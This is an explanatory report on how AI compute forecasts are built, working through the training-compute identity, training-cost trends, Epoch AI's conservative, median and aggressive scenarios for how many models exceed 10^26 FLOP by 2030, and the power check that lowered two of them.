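# How AI forecasters build conservative and aggressive scenarios from cost trends, slowdowns, infrastructure plans and power checks

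## What a compute scenario is made of

A compute scenario is a projection of how much computing power AI developers will use if certain assumptions about money, chips and electricity hold. Most such projections concern training, in which a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal settings until it performs well. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model, and the largest training run is the one that uses the most in a given year. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI computing, lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

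Forecasters build compute scenarios because compute is one of the few things about future AI that they can count. Performance has improved with compute so regularly that researchers fit equations, called scaling laws, to the relationship. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the pattern has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. It also warns that the pattern is only an observed regularity, may break down at larger scales, and predicts technical scores rather than usefulness. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", so officials need a rough estimate of how many models will cross it. Builders also need forecasts early, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and a chip factory takes three to five.

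### Scenarios, forecasts and intervals

A scenario has the form "if this, then that" and need not include a probability. A forecast, as the term is used here, gives the chance that something will happen.

One chapter by Bengio and colleagues includes both scenarios and probability forecasts. The OECD supplied four scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four plausible but gives no probabilities. The chapter also reports a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among skilled generalist forecasters. Readers can later check whether people who give such answers are well calibrated, but they can check an OECD-style scenario only by asking whether its assumptions came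 true and whether the outcome followed from them.

People confuse scenarios with forecasts, usually by treating the middle line on a chart as a prediction. Fortune (2024) published an Epoch AI projection in which the hardware for the most expensive model would cost $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI called the median line "a naive extrapolation" from past data and said it was not a forecast that weighed everything relevant.

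A scenario can also have a confidence interval. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of large models in three scenarios, each with a shaded 80% interval. The intervals reflect uncertainty about chips, the length of training runs and how compute is spread across models. They leave out uncertainty about investment because each scenario fixes its own investment path. The interval around the low scenario therefore shows how much the count might vary if investment did stall, but it doesn't include the probability of a stall.

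### The identity behind the numbers

Nearly every projection of the largest training run rests on one multiplication:

*training compute = money spent on hardware × FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × duration in seconds*

The money here is the hardware acquisition cost, the up-front price of the chips, servers and networking in a cluster. FLOP/s per dollar, or price-performance, is the computing speed that a dollar of this hardware buys. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, which is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and some fail. Epoch AI's 2025 projection uses 20–60%, the range in its historical data.

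A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, has a combined peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Each chip is roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of servers and networking. At $40,000 per chip, the cluster costs $4 billion and provides 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of peak speed per dollar. At 40% utilisation it delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

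A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. A utilisation of 40% measured against the 16-bit peak is therefore the same rate of work as 20% measured against the 8-bit peak. A forecaster who takes the speed from one format and the utilisation from the other will be wrong by a factor of two.

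Each H100 in the same cluster is rated at 0.7 kW, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling need power too. At 1.3 kW per chip, 100,000 chips draw 130 MW. This is power capacity, the rate at which a facility can draw electricity. Electricity use is that rate multiplied by time, so 130 MW for 2,400 hours is 312 gigawatt-hours. Developers announce capacity in gigawatts (GW), whereas bodies such as the International Energy Agency publish use in terawatt-hours (TWh) per year. One GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh.

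Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, close to the 240 million and 312 in the example. Grok 4's estimated compute is about 45% higher than the example's, which would mean that each chip did more useful work per second. A gap of that size is ordinary in this field. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses the label "Confident" for compute estimates accurate to within a factor of three.

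### What a run costs

The example cluster costs $4 billion, but the run uses it for only 100 days and the owner keeps the chips afterwards, so only part of that price counts toward the cost of the run.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, answered by charging each run with the value its hardware lost while the run was using it. They took 41 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. For each they looked up or estimated the price of the chips and added servers and networking. They then assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips offer more speed per dollar, which leaves it worth about 72% of its price after a year. Their formula, before the cost of energy, comes to this:

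*cost of the run ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32*

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. If the chips in the example are new, the run costs about $350 million, less than a tenth of the purchase price. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million for the run, including energy, and $800 million for the hardware. Either figure can be called the cost of GPT-4, though the second is twenty times the first.

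The cost is different again if the chips are rented. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which would price the example at $360 million to $720 million. Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs from rental prices, and these were on average about twice as high as with their preferred method.

The two methods agree much better on growth. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost charged to the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices and on purchase cost both gave 2.5. The data are weakest for Google's own chips, which had no market price because Google did not sell them. Excluding them raises the growth rate to about 3. The estimates also omit the cost of the data centre building and of acquiring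 training data.

Cottier and colleagues extended the cost trend from GPT-4's $40 million and projected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. They noted that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expected spending close to that level as early as 2024.

With that date almost here, the public evidence is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put frontier runs at about $500 million and the next generation at $1–10 billion. In July 2026 the writer Dror Poleg, who charts the record training cost in Epoch AI's database, put it at roughly ten times GPT-4's, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it about eighteen times. Yet Epoch AI's current figure for the growth of training costs is 3.5 times a year, faster than the old trend. Missing data probably explains much of the discrepancy, since leading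 developers have been publishing fewer details of how they train their models.

A billion-dollar training run is certainly affordable by now. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, if half of the spending went to research and development and a tenth of that half to the final training of released models, final training would get about $2 billion a year. Those shares are roughly OpenAI's in 2025 and 2024, respectively. It is not publicly known whether any single run has cost as much as $1 billion, so the 2024 projection is neither confirmed nor refuted.

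### Growth rates multiply

Because the identity is a product, the yearly growth factors of its parts multiply. In Cottier and colleagues' work, purchase cost grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, price-performance by about 1.4 and the length of runs by about 1.2. With steady utilisation, compute should have grown by a factor of 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 4.2 a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4 for notable models since 2010. Multiplying the factors is the right method, but the close match is partly luck because the figures cover different periods.

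If developers spent the same amount on their largest cluster every year and the other two trends continued, compute would still grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

A forecaster who starts from the purchase price of a cluster has to include training duration as a separate factor, because a longer run does not raise that price. A longer run does raise the cost charged to the run, so multiplying that cost by duration counts duration twice. Epoch AI's current trends are consistent when using the cost charged to the run. Costs growing 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49 times a year imply that training compute grows 5.2 times a year, compared with a measured 5 times a year for frontier language models.

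Small disagreements about yearly growth rates become large ones over five years. Compute that grows fourfold each year increases 1,024-fold in that time, compared with 3,125-fold if it grows fivefold each year. The number of years counted matters just as much. Bengio and colleagues give two figures for how much the compute of the largest models could grow by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold, which correspond to three and five years of fivefold annual growth.

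### Whose compute, and which chips

The largest training run, the company that trains it and the world as a whole involve very different amounts of compute. To compare them, analysts convert every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A recent Google chip, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

The example run used 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide.

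Only a small part of a company's compute goes into the final training runs for its released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs took 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. A forecaster who assumes that all of a company's chips go into one training run will therefore greatly overestimate that run's compute.

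Computing capacity can also grow faster than power capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's power capacity went from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW and then 1.9 GW, about tripling each year, while its computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly quadrupled.

A compute scenario includes both the existing stock of chips and the number manufacturers add each year. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in operation, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. A six-month lag would lower the estimate to 12 million. Cumulative sales had tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. Compute can keep growing even if annual sales stop growing. If sales had stayed at 13 million in 2026, the stock would still have grown by about two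 thirds.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Cost charged to a frontier run | 2.4× | 2016–2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI compute | about 3× | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
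| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 | Epoch AI |

These rates cannot all continue indefinitely, because a training run cannot use more compute than its company has, and a company cannot have more than the world's total. Epoch AI illustrates this with two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years.

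### Where the assumptions come from

A forecaster needs assumptions to get a number from the identity, and usually starts with past trends. Cottier and colleagues' cost series is a typical example. Trends have the advantage of being measured, but they don't show when they will end.

Forecasters use supply limits to estimate a ceiling on compute: how many chips factories can make, how much power the grid can deliver to one place, and how much capital companies can raise. Actual compute may stay far below that ceiling if investors lose interest. Announced plans are closer to what companies intend. Bengio and colleagues mention $65 billion from Meta and $500 billion from OpenAI for computing infrastructure. But companies may not build everything they announce, and such sums cover far more than one training run.

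The last kind of evidence is a sense-check of the total that a scenario implies. The forecaster works back from the projected training to the power, money or chips it would need, and compares the result with independent estimates of what the world could supply. A run 100 times larger than the example, on the same chips and over the same 100 days, would draw 13 GW, nearly seven times the capacity of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A scenario that includes such a run next year is wrong, however well it fits the trend. Epoch AI used all four kinds of evidence for its 2025 scenarios and revised them because of the sense-check.

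## Epoch AI's three scenarios for the number of large AI models

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable AI models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by each year up to 2030. Epoch classes a model as notable in its database if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, unusually expensive to train or historically important. The first notable model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch projected that the total would reach 61 by the start of 2030 in its conservative scenario, 235 in the median and 528 in the aggressive.

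The number of large models matters because several laws base developers' duties on training compute. Developers whose general-purpose models pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026). A regulator can study five models closely, but if 200 qualify, it needs far more staff or a higher threshold.

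The European Commission can raise the EU threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for when or by how much. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

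### From six inputs to a count

Epoch AI's calculation has six inputs. Hardware investment, price-performance and training duration determine the size of the largest training run in a year, through the identity described in the previous section. The other three are the number of notable models published that year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of compute across models.

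To estimate how training compute is spread across models, Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the compute of models published between 2010 and 2024 and recorded how far above or below the line each model fell. It then rescaled these distances so that the largest run equals 1 and every other model is a fraction of it, usually a small one. Next, it reshaped the top of the distribution until it held the desired number of models above 0.1. For each future year, it drew the scenario's number of models at random, multiplied each fraction by the size of that year's largest run, and counted the results above 10²⁶ FLOP.

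If the largest training run of a year uses 10²⁸ FLOP, a model passes 10²⁶ FLOP when its fraction of that compute is above 0.01. If developers publish 100 notable models that year, with 8 sampled fractions above 0.1 and another 22 between 0.01 and 0.1, the year adds 30 models to the count. If the largest run had used only 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cut-off would have been 0.2, and at most 8 of these models would have passed.

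The scenarios differ in investment, the total number of models and the number of models close in size to the largest training run. Epoch AI chose to vary these three inputs because they are easy to interpret, are supported by data and meaningfully affect the result. The other inputs follow the same path in every scenario, apart from the random variation that produces the 80% intervals.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
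|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Yearly growth this implies from $3 billion in early 2025 | 1.6× | 2.3× | 3.2× |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
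| First model above 10²⁸ FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

The growth rates in the second row are simple arithmetic on Epoch AI's starting and final values. They turn out to be important.

### The inputs that stay the same

To project price-performance, Epoch AI started from the H100 and assumed that chips would become about 1.4 times faster each year while their price rose by up to 20%. In the median case, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much speed each year. The H100 went on sale in September 2022, but the projection places it in July 2023 because models trained on a new chip have appeared an average of ten months after the chip.

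That assumption now looks a little low compared with Epoch AI's current figure of 1.49× a year, although the newer figure describes the average dollar spent on AI chips rather than the hardware used for the largest run. After five years at the faster rate, the same money would buy about twice as much compute as in the median projection.

Training duration starts at 100 days, roughly how long Grok-3 and GPT-4 took to train. At the low end of the range it stays at 100 days, since competition pushes companies to release models often. At the high end it grows by 31% a year until it levels off at about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer chips. The median path grows by 13% a year and reaches about six months in 2030.

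A separate Epoch AI analysis also points to faster growth. Using data on 38 large language models released after 2020, Epoch AI projected that training runs would reach the nine-month limit by around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute could grow more slowly once runs stop getting longer, though developers could compensate by using more chips.

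### Money for the largest run

The conservative scenario starts from clusters that companies were already building. Bloomberg had reported a cluster of 400,000 Nvidia chips that was due for completion by mid-2026. Epoch AI assumed that these were GB200 chips, sold in servers of 72 for about $3 million each:

*400,000 ÷ 72 × $3 million ≈ $17 billion*

In this scenario the company finishes and uses the cluster, but progress in AI disappoints and nobody pays for anything much larger. Investment levels off and is $30 billion in 2030, less than twice the cost of the cluster already under way. Epoch AI ruled out a fall in investment because training compute had grown for 15 years and companies had announced large building plans.

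This is a sensible way to set a lower bound, since a cluster under construction is better evidence than a trend line. But Epoch AI now puts the capital cost of a single data centre, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at $35 billion. That probably includes buildings and power equipment, which the scenario leaves out, so the hardware alone may cost less than $30 billion. Even so, this one site has come close to the 2030 figure about four years early. The conservative scenario can still come true if developers own such clusters but never devote a whole one to a single training run.

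In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy and expect trillions in revenue within a decade. Companies build faster than expected because they get around permitting rules. Epoch AI cites as a precedent a US executive order that opened federal land to AI infrastructure. The largest cluster costs $1 trillion in 2030.

Epoch AI's median scenario starts from investment of about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, close to the estimated $4 billion cost of the first phase of Colossus, the Memphis cluster that trained Grok-3. Epoch AI says investment has historically grown about 3× a year, notes that AI companies' revenue has grown at a similar pace, and expects the trend to continue until 2030. In this scenario, growth then slows to 20% a year as power and chips run short.

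### Why $200 billion is not the trend

Tripling every year for five years turns $3 billion into about $730 billion, which is much closer to the aggressive figure of $1 trillion than to the median of $200 billion. Reaching the median takes growth of only 2.3× a year and reaching the aggressive figure takes 3.2×, so it is the aggressive scenario that roughly continues the trend.

The compute figures have the same problem. Epoch AI derived the 3× annual growth in spending by dividing the growth of training compute, 4.6× a year, by the growth in price-performance and training duration, which gives 4.6 ÷ (1.3 × 1.13), or about 3.1. It also states that the median scenario sustains the 4.6× trend. But if spending reaches $200 billion in 2030, it grows 2.3× a year, and compute grows by 2.3 × 1.3 × 1.13, or about 3.4× a year. After five years, the largest run would be about four and a half times smaller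 than the trend implies.

Epoch AI lowered the median from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion because of a check on total power demand, described in the next section. This explains part of the gap, but the original $300 billion was already far below $730 billion and implies growth of 2.5× a year.

The dates may explain some of the remaining gap. Tripling every year for four years gives $243 billion, so a projection that started a year later or ended a year earlier would be close to the published figure. A slowdown before 2030 would have the same effect, but in the text the slowdown comes after 2030.

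Epoch AI's charts fit the slower path better, since the first model above 10²⁸ FLOP arrives in 2027 in the aggressive scenario and in 2028 in the median. If investment had tripled every year in the median scenario, the largest runs in the two scenarios would have grown at nearly the same average rate and would probably have crossed 10²⁸ at about the same time. This is only suggestive, because aggressive investment might have grown fastest in the early years. Still, the counts seem to use the $200 billion path, which would mean the description is wrong. This doesn't explain why investment grows at 2.3× a year in a scenario that "simply extrapolates historical trends".

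$200 billion could still be a sound central estimate. In the same spring, Epoch AI published a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers, in which the hardware cost of the leading ones had doubled every year. Doubling from $3 billion gives $96 billion by 2030, so the 2.3× annual growth behind the $200 billion estimate falls between that trend and the one in the scenario report. More recent data suggest faster growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing by 3× a year and Anthropic's by 4×, though these figures cover all the companies' computing, not just the largest run. The $200 billion is best read as a judgement that growth will be somewhat slower than the scenario report's trend, which would give a figure more than three times as large.

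### How many models, and how many near the top

The number of notable models determines how many draws the calculation makes. Epoch AI counted only models with a known or estimated training compute, of which there were 44 in 2023. Linear growth of three or four models a year fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth, and the conservative scenario extends it to 68 models in 2030. But exponential growth fits better when the data start in 2000, and AI publications in general have grown exponentially, so Epoch AI used exponential growth of 18% a year for the median scenario.

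The yearly number of models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI suspects that this is mostly a delay in the data, because a model that qualifies by being highly cited needs 1,000 citations, which can take years to collect. An older copy of the database supports this, since the fall began even earlier there. The aggressive scenario reaches its figure of 310 by treating the whole dip as delay and continuing the 25% yearly growth of 2010 to 2021. But some of the dip may come from developers' growing secrecy, and a model whose compute nobody can estimate will never appear in this count.

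The median also has a smaller mismatch. Growth of 18% a year from 44 models in 2023 gives 140 in 2030, the number Epoch AI uses when it describes its dataset. The scenario table has 162, which needs growth of a little over 20% a year. The two counts differ by about a sixth, much less than the gap between the scenarios.

The number of models near the largest run reflects how concentrated AI development is. If one company is far ahead, few others come within a tenth of its largest run. The historical record is weak. Epoch AI used the historical median of 3 models for the conservative scenario and growth of 11% a year for the median scenario, which gives 11 models in 2030.

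For the aggressive scenario, Epoch AI set the number of large models at 18% of all notable models, or 56 in 2030. It chose 18% mainly to match an earlier forecast by its own staff. In July 2024, staff estimated how many models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, and their 90th percentile answers averaged 25. The aggressive count for 2026 therefore doesn't independently support the staff's forecast.

Epoch AI consulted its staff again on 24 March 2025. Thirteen people gave a median and a 10th and 90th percentile for investment in the largest run in 2028, and for the number of models near the largest run in 2027. The scenario paths pass roughly through the averages of these forecasts. This is weak support for the scenarios at best, since the forecasters were colleagues who worked with the same trends every day. Epoch AI could have used the percentiles to estimate roughly how likely each path is,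 which the scenarios don't show.

The scenarios also set all three inputs to lower the count or all three to raise it. Epoch AI concedes that low investment combined with high concentration "isn't necessarily likely" and says that it chose the combination because it gives the lowest counts. Low investment would arguably reduce concentration, because if the leading company stopped building larger clusters, its rivals would have time to catch up and more models would come within a tenth of the largest run. Low investment with many competitors would give a count somewhere between the published scenarios, as would high investment with one company far ahead. The range from 61 to 528 is therefore wider than uncertainty about any one input would make it.

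### What the counts imply

In the median scenario, the number of models rises from 10 by 2026 to about 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The first models at 10²⁷ FLOP appear about a year later, and there are more than 100 of them by 2030.

These are large shares of all notable models. The median path for total models adds up to about 480 between 2025 and 2029, so roughly half of them would have to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in the median scenario. The corresponding share is about a fifth in the conservative scenario and nearly two thirds in the aggressive one. The growth of the largest runs makes these shares more plausible. If the largest run of early 2025 was Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the investment figures and the median paths for the other inputs imply largest runs of roughly 3 × 10²⁸, 2 × 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ FLOP at the start of 2030 in the conservative, median and aggressive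 scenarios. In the median scenario, a model at the threshold would use about one two-thousandth of the compute of the largest.

The projected counts are too low for a regulator's purposes, because the database covers small models badly. When Epoch AI wrote the report, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. It warns that for models two or three orders of magnitude below the largest run, the true number could be four or more times its projection. By 2030, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be that far below the largest run, and the law would apply to it whether or not anyone cited it.

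*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. Sexton, using Epoch AI's projection, gives 357 notable models above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2030 and 239 above 10²⁶. On these figures, raising the threshold would by itself remove only a third of the notable models from the EU's list by 2030, so most of the benefit would have to come from the reviews.

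When Epoch AI published its report, it knew of only one other detailed forecast of such counts, released about a month earlier. That forecast put the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP at 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. Interpolating between Epoch AI's figures for 2028 and 2030 gives roughly 140 models at that date in its median scenario. This is close to the other forecast's upper limit. Epoch AI's conservative scenario would be near the lower limit, and its aggressive scenario would be far above the upper limit. Both forecasts use the same database, so any error in it would affect both.

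### Sensitivity and backtests

To see which inputs matter most, Epoch AI varied each one from its lowest to its highest value while holding the others fixed. The number of models near the largest run has a very large effect on the count above 10²⁶ FLOP in the first years, but almost none by 2030. As the worked example above shows, this is because only models close in size to the largest run can pass the threshold when that run is only a few times above it. Once the largest run is a hundred times above the threshold, most of the models that pass are much smaller than the largest run.

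The total number of models has a greater effect on the count of large models over time, as 10²⁶ FLOP goes from exceptional to ordinary. The shape of the compute distribution matters throughout and varies a lot from year to year. Swapping the 2010 distribution for the 2017 one can change the count by up to a factor of two. Investment has a smaller effect than either, but Epoch AI varied investment rather than the distribution between scenarios because a sum of money is easier to define and explain.

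This is a reasonable choice for presentation, but it affects what readers can learn from the scenarios. The cost of the largest cluster, the most discussed number in the report, is one of the weaker influences on the report's main result. It matters much more at higher thresholds. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the scenarios differ by two years on when the first model appears.

Price-performance and duration have little effect, which Epoch AI explains by comparing their ranges, a factor of 3 to 10, with a factor of about 300 for investment in 2030. But the published investment figures run from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33. The 300 may come from an earlier draft with wider scenarios, though even the preliminary aggressive figure of about $2 trillion would give only 67 if the conservative figure was the same. The ranking of the inputs could well hold with the smaller range, but the reason given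 for it is much weaker.

Epoch AI also backtested the method. It used data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by 5 models on average. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3 and the other large language models, the average error was 8.5 models.

These errors are hard to judge without knowing how many models passed each threshold. Only 44 notable models in 2023 had a compute estimate, and only a fraction of a total like that would pass a high threshold, so an error of 8.5 could be large relative to the actual count. In the backtests, Epoch AI also extended the past trend in compute directly rather than working out training compute from investment, which is the step that separates the scenarios. The results are therefore some evidence that the number of models and their spread can be extrapolated over a few years, but they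 don't test whether $200 billion is a good guess for 2030.

### The count so far

The three scenarios project about 10, 30 and 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, which is a few weeks away. The number that outsiders can identify is much closer to 10 than to 30, and probably below 10.

Epoch AI's most detailed public list ends around the middle of 2025 and contains 33 models estimated to have used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and the figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. Grok 4, which came out later, brings the total to three. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) said that "some recent models" were thought to be above 10²⁶ FLOP. Sexton wrote in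 May 2026 that "only a handful" were, but relied on Epoch AI pages from 2025.

The list is too incomplete and imprecise to show that the conservative scenario was right. Eight of its 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute estimate. Epoch AI estimated the compute of many others from their benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. If the estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, were too low by that factor, the true figure would be above 10²⁶. The list also doesn't cover models from the past year and a half, when the leading companies have had far more chips.

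There is also evidence that very large training runs were scarce in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general data. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, explained that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It also needed those GPUs to serve users and run experiments. Companies had also found that they could improve a model more cheaply by training it further after pretraining, especially in step-by-step reasoning. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

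Epoch AI counts a model and everything later trained from it as one, so DeepSeek-R1, which its developer built on DeepSeek-V3, does not add to the total. California's law instead requires developers to add up the compute of the first training run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. In the EU, a modified model can count as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. As companies put more compute into these later stages, a regulator's list can grow while Epoch AI's count of new base models barely changes.

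## How a check on total power lowered two of the scenarios

Each of the three scenarios sets a budget for only the cluster used for the year's largest training run. But the median scenario has 162 notable models in 2030 and the aggressive scenario has 310, so Epoch AI worked out how many chips and how much electricity all the projected models would need together. It concluded that early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed an unreasonable amount of power in 2030, and it lowered the investment in both.

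### From a list of models to gigawatts

For each future year, Epoch AI adds up the training compute of every projected model. It divides the total by the number of seconds in a year and by the speed that year's best chip achieves in practice. This gives the number of chips that could do all the training if they ran all year without a break. Multiplying that number by the power per chip gives the power capacity, and multiplying it by the cost per chip gives the hardware cost.

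Suppose the largest run uses 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and lasts half a year, which is roughly what the median scenario's inputs imply for 2030. In that scenario, all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, or about 10³⁰ FLOP. Suppose also that the best chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, costs $60,000 and draws 4 kW, including its share of servers and cooling. These chip figures are round numbers for illustration, not Epoch AI's.

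*work per chip in a year = 4 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP*

*chips = 10³⁰ ÷ (1.26 × 10²³) ≈ 8 million*

*power = 8 million × 4 kW = 32 GW*

*hardware = 8 million × $60,000 = $480 billion*

The largest run needs 3.2 million of these chips because it has to finish in six months. The chips cost about $190 billion and draw 13 GW. Total power is 2.5 times what this cluster draws, rather than five times, because other models can use the same chips during the other half of the year. A forecaster who checked only the largest run would therefore miss more than half of the power.

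The ratio of five depends on how many models come close to the largest. If twice as many did, total compute would nearly double even if the largest run stayed the same. The aggressive scenario's biggest cluster costs five times as much as the median scenario's, but its training runs need 14 times as much power. It needs the extra power because it has 56 models above a tenth of the largest run, while the median scenario has 11.

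### What Epoch AI changed

| | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest run in 2030, before the check | about $300 billion | about $2 trillion |
| Investment after the check | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Power for all training in 2030, before | about 75 GW | about 1,400 GW |
| Power for all training in 2030, after | about 50 GW | about 700 GW |
| Power for all training in 2026, after | about 1 GW | about 5 GW |

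The power figures in the "before" row, which are not Epoch AI's, assume that power rises in proportion to investment while the other inputs stay fixed, as follows from the method. By these figures, the first aggressive scenario needed more power than all US power plants can generate, which *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) puts at around 1,300 GW. EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry, wrote the paper with Epoch AI.

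The final totals are still enormous. Epoch AI compares 50 GW to Pennsylvania's summer generating capacity. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) can supply its computing equipment with about 1 GW, so the aggressive scenario's 700 GW would require the equivalent of nearly 700 such sites for training alone.

Buying all the hardware for the aggressive scenario would cost up to $13 trillion, almost half of US GDP in 2025 and more than a tenth of the world's. Epoch AI also calculated the cost as depreciation, with the hardware losing 36% of its value a year. It thinks the best estimate lies between the two figures, because some clusters would train several models.

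The conversion between money and power looks sound. Spending $13 trillion on 700 GW works out to about $19 billion per gigawatt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects a leading cluster in 2030 that costs $200 billion and draws 9 GW, or about $22 billion per gigawatt. But $13 trillion is far beyond current spending. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that worldwide capital spending on AI, including buildings and power equipment as well as chips, was approaching $1 trillion a year.

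### The yardsticks for 2030

To judge whether 50 GW or 700 GW was too much, Epoch AI estimated how much power all AI data centres would have. It started from an estimate of 11 GW worldwide in 2024 by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, and expected about 100 GW by 2030. On that basis, training would take about three quarters of all AI power in the first version of the median scenario and half in the final version, which Epoch AI considered feasible.

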